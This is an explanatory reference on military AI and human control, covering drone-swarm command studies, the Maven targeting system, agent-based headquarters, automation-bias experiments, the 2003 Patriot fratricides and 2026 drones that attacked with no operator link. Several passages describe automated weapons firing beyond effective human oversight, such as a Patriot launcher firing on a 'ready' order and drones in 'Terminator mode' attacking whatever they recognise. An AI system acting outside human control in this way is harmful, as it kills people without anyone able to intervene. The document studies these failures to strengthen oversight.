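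Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, studied swarms whose members do not take orders, such as birds near a runway. In virtual reality, 24 people used a helper robot to herd 25 creatures into a pen, as a shepherd uses a dog. The creatures kept some distance from each other, matched their neighbours' direction, stayed close to the group and fled from the helper. Each participant tried both steering the helper with a joystick and giving it one of four commands (circle left, circle right, drive the flock forward, or stop) while software worked out the path.

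With commands, participants penned an average of about 20 creatures in 90 seconds, against 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower, at 9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale. Both methods used a helper, so the study did not test whether a helper is better than direct control of the swarm. It does show that people can direct a group well through a short list of commands when the software can predict how the group will react.

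Ten of the 24 participants still preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two methods. They wanted to step in when the flock split or the helper circled too tightly. Commanders at Fort Campbell had similar trouble with stuck and stray robots, so a good interface probably has to let a commander quickly direct the whole group and correct individual robots.

Swarms also change size as robots fail or return, which most experiments ignore. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more reduced it. After a small drop in swarm size, people tended to report at least as much effort as those who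 had been watching the smaller group all along. This suggests that losing a few robots does not immediately reduce a commander's workload. The effects were modest, though, and software could spot a missing drone by itself, so the result is weak evidence about harder work such as choosing tactics.

### What one commander cannot check

At Fort Campbell, 1,901 printed squares, similar to QR codes, stood for civilians, enemy fighters, bombs, medics and other things around the town. A robot that read a square could look up what it meant, and the commander's display showed an icon. Some robots could then "neutralise" an enemy by sending a radio signal from close by. The squares let the companies concentrate on the size of the swarm, but they removed the hardest part of an attack, which is telling a fighter from a civilian.

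In one of Northrop's runs, 100 robots found about 600 of the squares in the first 20 minutes. If a person had needed ten seconds to judge each one, the checking would have taken 100 minutes, so five people would have had to do nothing else to keep up. Ten seconds is also very little time to decide whether a real person in a doorway is carrying a rifle or a broom.

They would also have needed pictures. Raytheon's team tried live video in earlier exercises, but it was of little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots kept losing contact. Inside buildings there was no live link. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the commander's workload, and that recognition software might too if it made more errors than the system made with the printed squares.

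A swarm commander therefore approves a tactic and a place. If the commander orders the robots to secure a building and they decide which of the people inside to attack, they would probably count as autonomous weapons, like a Fury that picks its own targets within limits set by a pilot. It is also unclear who would be responsible for an attack on someone no person had identified as a target.

Software could reduce the commander's workload by requiring a decision only when a robot proposes to attack. If robots proposed to attack one find in twenty, Northrop's run would have produced 30 requests, which at ten seconds each would have taken five of the 20 minutes. A single commander could manage that when little else was happening, but not while also rescuing stuck robots, so a second person should probably review the proposed attacks.

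That arrangement breaks down when the requests arrive together, as they do when robots are caught in the same ambush. A mass attack is meant to cause this. If 100 drones each found a target in the same minute, the last would wait more than 16 minutes for an answer, and many of the quadcopters at Fort Campbell would have run out of battery by then.

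## AI in headquarters: smaller staffs and machines that direct people

The sensors feeding a large headquarters find possible targets faster than its officers can check them, which is the swarm commander's problem on a bigger scale. The US military uses software called Maven Smart System to find and sort these targets and pass them through the approval process on one screen. Some reformers also want AI agents to do much of the staff's planning.

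### From finding a target to striking it

The officers and analysts who do this work form a targeting cell. Suppose a drone films what may be a rocket launcher in an orchard. A conventional cell would deal with it roughly as follows:

1. An analyst watching the video notices the vehicle.
2. Other analysts compare the video with radar images and intercepted signals to confirm what the vehicle is, and work out its exact position.
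3. Officers check that it is a lawful target and look for civilians and friendly troops nearby.
4. They rank it against the other targets on the commander's list.
5. An artillery officer looks for a gun, missile or aircraft that is within range and has suitable ammunition.
6. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the strike.
7. The unit fires, and analysts study new images to see whether it hit.

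These steps used to run through "eight or nine systems", with people moving data between them by hand, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, quoted in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The launcher might have left the orchard before they finished. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven in 2017, estimated that people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

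Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds, puts these steps on a single map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in live footage, and an analyst confirms or rejects it. The system then proposes a ranked list of weapons, which the user can compare by flight time, distance and fuel. The strike request goes to the officer who can approve it, and images of the damage later appear on the same screen.

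The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that sends troops to crises at short notice, helped develop the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Each began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software every 90 days, on the same schedule as the exercises. When a change in the weather made the image recognition worse, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to correct it.

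### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence that Maven saves staff comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a research centre at Georgetown University. Probasco reported that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which drew on more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

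The result is an informed judgement based on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise. Many of the people interviewed had helped to build the system. Probasco left out details of how it works because the military still uses it, and her comparison gives neither a number of targets per day nor an error rate.

The two headcounts may also cover different things, since the 20 people were in the cell itself, while the 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported the earlier one. A like-for-like count would add to the 20 the people who run the satellites, train the image recognition and maintain the software, work that involved at least 21 companies. The corps also achieved its result in an exercise, where mistakes don't kill anyone, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

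Later writers have sometimes made the claim stronger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Georgetown study for the statement that Maven cut the time needed for targeting by a factor of 100. The hundredfold difference in the study is in the number of people, at a similar level of performance. Maven still plausibly saves a lot of work, since software can remove jobs like copying data between nine systems.

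Army leaders hope a firing unit will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to fire on a target. If 20 people shared this work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A critic in Responsible Statecraft replied that people cannot verify targets fast enough for 1,000 strikes a day, and that an officer who approves a machine's suggestion is only ratifying it.

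Whether people can verify 1,000 targets in a day depends on the size of the staff. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or 42 officers on twelve-hour shifts. A regional headquarters could find 42 officers. But a cell of 20 people, each working twelve hours, would have about 14 minutes per target for everything, including finding it. So an army can use Maven to check more targets with the same staff, or the same number of targets with a smaller staff, but if it uses the whole gain to move faster and cut staff, the checks will get worse. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, when they had more time.

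Faster targeting can increase destruction even if every target is lawful. The laws of war allow soldiers to attack enemy forces but do not oblige them to attack every lawful target, and armies have often left some alone because they could not find or reach them all. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) compares a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day and so matches the staff's yearly total in two days. He suggests presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He accepts that this could encourage an enemy to hide among civilians. It is also unclear whether an army in a bitter war would destroy much less without the software.

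Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza shows how much depends on the rules commanders set. According to Responsible Statecraft, Israeli officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member the system flagged, and spent only seconds on each approval. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. On both accounts, the commanders who set the limits are at least as answerable for the results as the officer who approved each strike.

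### Rebuilding the staff around agents

Maven speeds up one part of a headquarters without changing its structure. The strategy scholar Benjamin Jensen would change the structure too. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (July 2025), he and Strohmeyer argued that American staffs are too slow and still follow a 200-year-old pattern from Napoleon's time. Headquarters have added people for air, space and information, and each addition requires more coordination and brings less benefit. Jensen described this as "too many cooks in the kitchen" in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025). A large headquarters is also easy to find, and the Chinese military plans to attack American command networks with missiles, jamming and cyberattacks.

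As an alternative to large conventional staffs, Jensen and Strohmeyer propose a small staff whose AI agents combine intelligence reports, assess threats and draft options. They examined three designs, Networked, Relational and Adaptive, and judged the Adaptive one the most effective and resilient. In that design, people and agents keep revising the plan as events change. The researchers report that small staffs with agents produced better options faster than large conventional ones.

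They also found that the agents need more computing power than headquarters have, that the networks are vulnerable to attack, and that too few officers understand AI well enough to supervise it. Officers also have to check the agents' recommendations and be ready to take over if the network fails. The need to take over limits how far the staff can shrink, because ten officers who have always relied on agents may be unable to do the work of a hundred without them. In The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), Jensen called for stress tests against cyberattack and jamming, and for big changes in how the military educates officers.

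The Pentagon's AI office paid for the research, and Matthew Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the military. A trial of one of its products, Donovan, was less encouraging. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team of staff officers used Donovan to plan a campaign in the Pacific. The team's first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw 30 minutes into play, and one member still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

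In a second exercise that month, students had to propose a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Taiwan did not appear in their answers or in the model's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI is inherently unable to reason about situations without precedent, so it cannot support decisions that depend on such reasoning. One exercise is weak evidence for such a general claim. The prompts did not mention Taiwan either, and the war-college system ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than those available now. Their evidence about people is still relevant, because a stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes and so gives officers fewer reasons to doubt it. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before putting it to the model, and to see the model fail in training before they rely on it in operations.

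Agents also make a headquarters dependent on the company that supplies the model. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first leading model on classified networks and powered Maven's language features. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, according to CSIS. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that replacing the model on classified systems took a lot of work and that the department would never again rely on a single one. Replacing the model would disrupt a staff built around agents much more than one that uses them for a few tasks.

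### Faster headquarters and mission command

Jensen and his critics, Wilcox and Metcalf, all say they are defending mission command. Jensen thinks bloated headquarters endanger it, since every extra section sends questions and instructions down the chain of command. Wilcox and Metcalf think the danger comes from AI agents, because mission command rests on trust between people and on a commander's feel for the troops.

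The example of the lieutenant at the beginning of this reference, who saw trucks turning onto a forest track, shows how both could be right. Suppose the brigade's software had detected the trucks first. The brigade could send her the picture and leave her to act on it, and she would understand the situation better and decide sooner. With the same software and the same picture, a brigade officer could instead order her squad to the track.

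Some evidence favours the first outcome. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and, if Palantir's growth figures are right, about 80,000 a year later, so the picture is no longer confined to a few senior headquarters. Maven can also tailor what it shows to each user's role. In the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Adam Ropelewski argues that AI can give leaders a shared understanding of the fight and relieve staffs of routine work, but warns that leaders who rely on its recommendations may stop using their initiative. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to prevent this by teaching with tactical games that use AI and giving every soldier basic training in data.

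Other evidence points towards control from the top. General Michael Kurilla championed Maven at the XVIII Airborne Corps and took elements of it with him when he moved up to lead Central Command, according to C4ISRNET. During the Iran war, Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. A user can see a target and order the strike from the same screen, which makes it easier for a general to intervene.

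Neither body of evidence shows what has happened to small units, because user numbers do not show who makes the decisions, and strikes on prepared targets at the start of a war are usually planned centrally anyway. A direct test would compare exercises with and without the software, and count how many decisions battalion and company commanders made themselves and how often a higher headquarters overruled them. Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that the software speeds up whichever level has the authority to approve strikes. An army that wants to protect mission command should therefore write down which strikes a brigade or battalion may approve without asking, and under what conditions a general may step in.

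### Minotaurs and centaurs

Paul Scharre calls a team in which people direct machines a "centaur", after the creature of Greek myth with a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect many teams to look more like the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. They think AI will often choose the goals and targets, and people will do the physical work. They point to Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to fetch and from where.

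**Software does the mental work of war better than robots do the physical work.** A computer can combine satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals to find a target, but people still have to load the howitzer, dig the position and clear the building. Robots have improved since 2023, as DARPA's test at Fort Knox showed. Sparrow and Henschke make an exception for the air, where machines move easily, and that exception matters more now that aerial drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. But the claim still largely holds on the ground, where even the Ukrainian unit NC13 finds that its robots cannot clear a trench.

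**Choosing a target often needs little moral judgement.** In a particular area, every enemy tank or submarine may be a lawful target, and software can tell a tank from a bus. This argument is much more convincing at sea than in a town, where a fighter may look like anyone else. Even a tank's crew may be trying to surrender. The premise therefore supports using minotaurs in some kinds of fighting, which is all Sparrow and Henschke claim.

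An army can get much of the speed that software offers before it has to let software allocate targets. Maven's gains seem to come mostly from collecting and moving data, with a person still approving each strike. This weakens the argument that competition will force armies to hand over the decision. That argument assumes that people will be too slow as machines make battles faster, so an army that leaves targeting to software will defeat one that does not. The assumption is more plausible for defence against missiles, where the whole engagement may last seconds.

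If software prevents friendly fire and shortens the time that troops are exposed to danger, commanders seem to owe it to their soldiers to accept its direction. The main objection is that a machine should not send people to their deaths, because it cannot respect them as persons or justify its orders to them. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human generals also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist. This reply is weakened by the fact that soldiers who enlist agree to obey people who are themselves bound by military law and can be punished for reckless orders. If a soldier is killed on a machine's instruction and the parents want someone held responsible, Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to place responsibility on a person further up the chain of command. This leaves open whether that person could have foreseen the order.

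**People will defer to the machine so much that its advice works like an order.** Someone who overrules a reliable system puts comrades at risk, so few will do it. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that some automatic air-defence guns are already minotaurs, although a person officially approves each engagement. Much of the argument depends on this deference, because without it the software remains an adviser, and researchers have tested whether people do defer in this way.

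Sparrow and Henschke concede that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn and depends on how one draws the team's boundary. A squad that follows a software leader looks like a minotaur, but it becomes part of a centaur once a human captain directs the software. In the US Army's terms, the machine would exercise control and the captain would still hold command. The captain's command protects the squad only if the captain monitors the software's orders.

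### Do officers accept a machine's advice?

Psychologists distinguish two opposite errors. Automation bias means trusting a machine too much, and algorithm aversion means rejecting its advice too readily.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes, using a replica of a real targeting system. They approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave them more detail about the information behind a recommendation. The study found no sign of automation bias.

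That is good evidence against the idea that officers automatically prefer machines, but it does not show that they approve the right strikes. Officers can trust a machine less than they trust a human analyst and still trust it too much. Explanations that remove this difference in trust may help or harm, depending on whether the recommendation is sound. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations.

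In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and asked them to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After answering, the cadets usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

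In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials if the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% if testing was still going on. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

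The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures probably overstate aversion to AI. They count everyone who kept their answer when the advice was correct, and the totals imply that this includes people who had already answered correctly. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right without help, so in most of the 44.4% of trials they probably agreed with the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

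Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the comparison cannot prove it. The cadets were more skilled at the task, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the public did, when AI chatbots had become common. They still did better after statistical controls for skill and knowledge of AI. Cadets are also not yet officers, and misidentifying a picture in a test has no consequences.

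Distrust of automated systems can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Patriot crews made the opposite error in 2003, when they trusted a system that had misidentified friendly aircraft.

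The experiments appear to contradict the war-college game, in which an officer defended a bad plan because the machine had approved it. This may be because the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, while the war-college team asked the machine first and then built on its plan. Maven is closer to the second case, because the yellow box is already on the screen when the analyst looks. For a sample of targets, a headquarters could follow the cadets' procedure by showing analysts the images without the boxes and comparing their answers with the machine's.

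Software can also influence people by directing their attention, without advising them. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 students, most of them in officer training, protected a simulated convoy with drones and air strikes. An eye-tracker followed their gaze, and if they missed an important change for three seconds, the display flashed a warning or a red box. The students performed better with these cues than without them, although 88% said afterwards that they had not noticed the cues. A follow-up with 35 participants, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026), found that adding sounds to the cues worked better still. However, commanders who do not notice such cues cannot object when the software directs their attention to the wrong place.

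None of these experiments lasted long enough for people to get used to a machine that is nearly always right. Earlier research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with unreliable ones. In a better test, officers would use an accurate system for several weeks before researchers introduced a few errors. Some of those errors should be missing alerts, because the West Point study could detect only cases where someone followed bad advice, not cases where nobody acted because the screen showed no threat.

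## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: supervising an automatic weapon

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aviators. Each time it had reported an incoming missile, and the soldiers supervising it believed the report.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van, where a small crew watches the objects that the radar is tracking. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's present definitions. (The Pentagon's rules make exceptions for some defensive weapons of this kind.)

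Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary air traffic, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. The Army at first told crews not to use it, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The Army came out of that war very confident in Patriot. Hawley warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the people he spoke to ignored his advice.

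In 2003 Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, at least eight of them successfully. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

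### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. It recognises such missiles by their flight path and other features, and its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.

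The soldiers also used "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer. Its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. (The same fault might have silenced that reply too.)

Battalion headquarters might have helped, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the soldiers could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

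The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. The difference matters because the board thought that, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

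### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The units could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave commanders a second chance to check each target.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 from central Iraq back to his aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", according to the US Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

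The Post reported that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". Hawley explains that the tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to have them prepared. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know that this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

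Hawley also thinks the track was never White's aircraft. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. On this account, the interceptor flew towards a ballistic missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. According to Central Command's summary, however, the operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Either way, the second battery's report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because whatever misled one Patriot radar could also mislead another.

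### Software, training and organisation

| Kind of fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and equipment | Broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles; an IFF failure with no cockpit warning | A false missile track; an automatic mode in which readying a launcher could fire it |
| Training | Drills in firing early and trusting the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | A director who did not know, or did not remember, what the order would do |
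| Organisation | A battery without its communications equipment or one set of IFF codes; return routes that ignored Patriot positions | Batteries and a command centre that reinforced one another's error; a standby procedure that changed what "ready" meant |

No single fault explains either loss. A working IFF reply would have saved the Tornado, and narrower criteria or a short delay might have too. The standby procedure was a sensible response to the first accident, but it created a new way for the second to happen, because an order that sounded like preparation now removed the last barrier to firing.

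Responsibility for air defence was also split. The land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's Patriots, while an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence and coordinated the airspace. Both headquarters had liaison staff, yet the Tornado's published route home took no account of where the Patriots were.

Hawley's team traced many of the faults to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers did not fully fix this, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

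### Why a veto may not give control

In automatic mode, hesitating has the same effect as approving the shot. The supervisor can in principle veto every wrong shot, but has to notice the error, be sure enough of it to overrule the machine, and act before launch. An operator can still abort a Patriot in flight, but that allows only a little more time.

The supervisor also needs information that does not come from the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little to go on except a missile symbol on a screen and an unanswered IFF query. The computer had used the missing reply, among other features, to classify the track, so the crew's check repeated part of that classification.

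The large number of friendly aircraft made false alarms more likely than they seemed. If the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms in 41,000 sorties. With nine real ballistic missiles to detect, nearly a third of its alarms would be false. Of the 11 actual engagements by US Patriot units, two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A crew that knew only that the system was highly accurate would have had no reason to expect such a high share of errors.

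Their training made it harder still. Hawley described Patriot's culture as one of "trusting the system without question". The crews probably also trusted Patriot more because of its apparent success in 1991, just as the West Point cadets more readily followed a well-tested adviser.

Operators also lose skill when a machine does the work. Those who mostly watch are slower to notice a problem and to take over, and long quiet periods make it hard to pay attention. Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army made matters worse by putting inexperienced soldiers in key posts and moving them on before they became expert.

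Hawley writes that US rules had required "positive human control" of such systems for about two decades, but nobody had clearly defined it. Developers and commanders could say they met the requirement if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. It still differs from a weapon with no supervisor, because its crew could in theory receive better training.

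### Who took the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that such supervisors, as the nearest human operators, often take the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. Her term "moral crumple zone" compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to regain control. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and was replacing the parts. Two of the pilots also had little practice flying by hand because they had flown mostly automated aircraft.

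Elish does not think that this happens after every accident. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The operators' only sign of the fault was patients' reports of pain. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already placed the blame on the manufacturer.

Neither Patriot crew was punished for the shootdowns. Investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004). In December 2004, Central Command said the F/A-18 case warranted no disciplinary action. The father of White, the F/A-18's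 pilot, was a former combat pilot himself and told the Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

The concept fits better in two other ways. First, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that the director had enough information to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command's announcement suggests that the recommendation went no further, though a reprimand can be an administrative measure that falls short of discipline. Second, Central Command's public summary attributed the accident to operators who mistook an aircraft for a missile. It did not explain what had misled them or mention that a launcher in automatic mode could fire without a separate order.

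An airline pilot is by regulation the final authority over the aircraft, whereas a soldier who follows the rules of engagement can point to the commander who approved them. That ought to move responsibility upwards, but no public account shows that a senior commander or developer answered personally for either loss. The harm was foreseeable, because tests had revealed the misclassifications and Hawley had warned about the automatic mode 11 years earlier, so this was not a responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense. Many people far from the shootdowns could have acted on those warnings, and the inquiries spread the fault among them.

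The crumple zone idea fits another military accident better. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, according to *Machine Failing* (2024). The study traces both the collision and the Patriot losses partly to how the US military buys and develops software.

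### Can better crews restore control?

Immediately after White's death, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented another mistake of the same kind, but it also left Patriot barely usable, because asking for permission often takes too long against a ballistic missile. No more Iraqi missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

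The Army later made more lasting changes. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting, "Weapon Safe", that requires an operator's explicit consent before each engagement. Unlike under the standby procedure, an order to prepare does not become an order to fire. The Army also tested a fire coordination centre, which would give the decision to a larger, better-informed team than the two-person crew in the van. Crews now train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classification.

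Requiring human consent to fire might not alone have saved either aircraft. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves after their checks, and the soldiers in the second case were confident that they were under attack. Weapon Safe lets people decide whether to fire, but they need better information and more skill to decide differently.

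Hawley's team argued that crews could acquire that skill through training in which expert instructors expose them to hard and ambiguous cases instead of drilling them in fixed procedures. A demonstration with soldiers from an active Patriot unit gave positive results. Other organisations, such as nuclear submarine crews and air traffic control, manage dangerous and complex work with few accidents.

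The best evidence against this optimism comes from a 2006 test of new Patriot software. The Army had made some of the recommended changes, yet the crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft in conditions like those of 2003. Hawley's team had warned beforehand that the crews' training was inadequate, so the test shows how hard it was for the Army to provide good training, even for a test designed around the problem, and not that good training fails. By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and still reassigned operators too soon, and Hawley had come to doubt that people can reliably supervise such a system at all.

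In a more recent case, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. An enemy attack that came earlier than the crew expected added to the strain, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

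Removing the automation would not end such mistakes. The main suspect in the shootdown of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 is a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, not a ground-based system (Matt Ryan, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*). Operators can also trust a machine too little. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that checks each one may let some through, and Hawley still favours a high degree of automation for that situation.

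An army could keep the automatic mode for ballistic missiles and require consent for anything that might be an aircraft. That would help with cases like the Tornado, but not with White's, in which the computer reported a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's proposals for safe return corridors for aircraft and better links between air-defence systems address both cases more directly, because they would give the crew evidence from outside their own radar.

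## Drones that attacked without an operator in 2026, and who answers

The soldiers who supervised Patriot had little time and poor information, but they could have stopped a launch. In two attacks that came to light in the summer of 2026, the drones had no link to an operator, so nobody could intervene once they were on their way. Ukrainian drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers in the first attack, which took place before 2026. In the second, in 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians.

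### The Ukrainian test

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described the earlier attack at a press event held by Ukraine's embassy in Britain. New Scientist published his account on 10 June. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, in about ten minutes. They then switched to "Terminator mode", in which software searched a set area and attacked whatever it recognised as a target. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Главком reported that the operators received no video and could not intervene.

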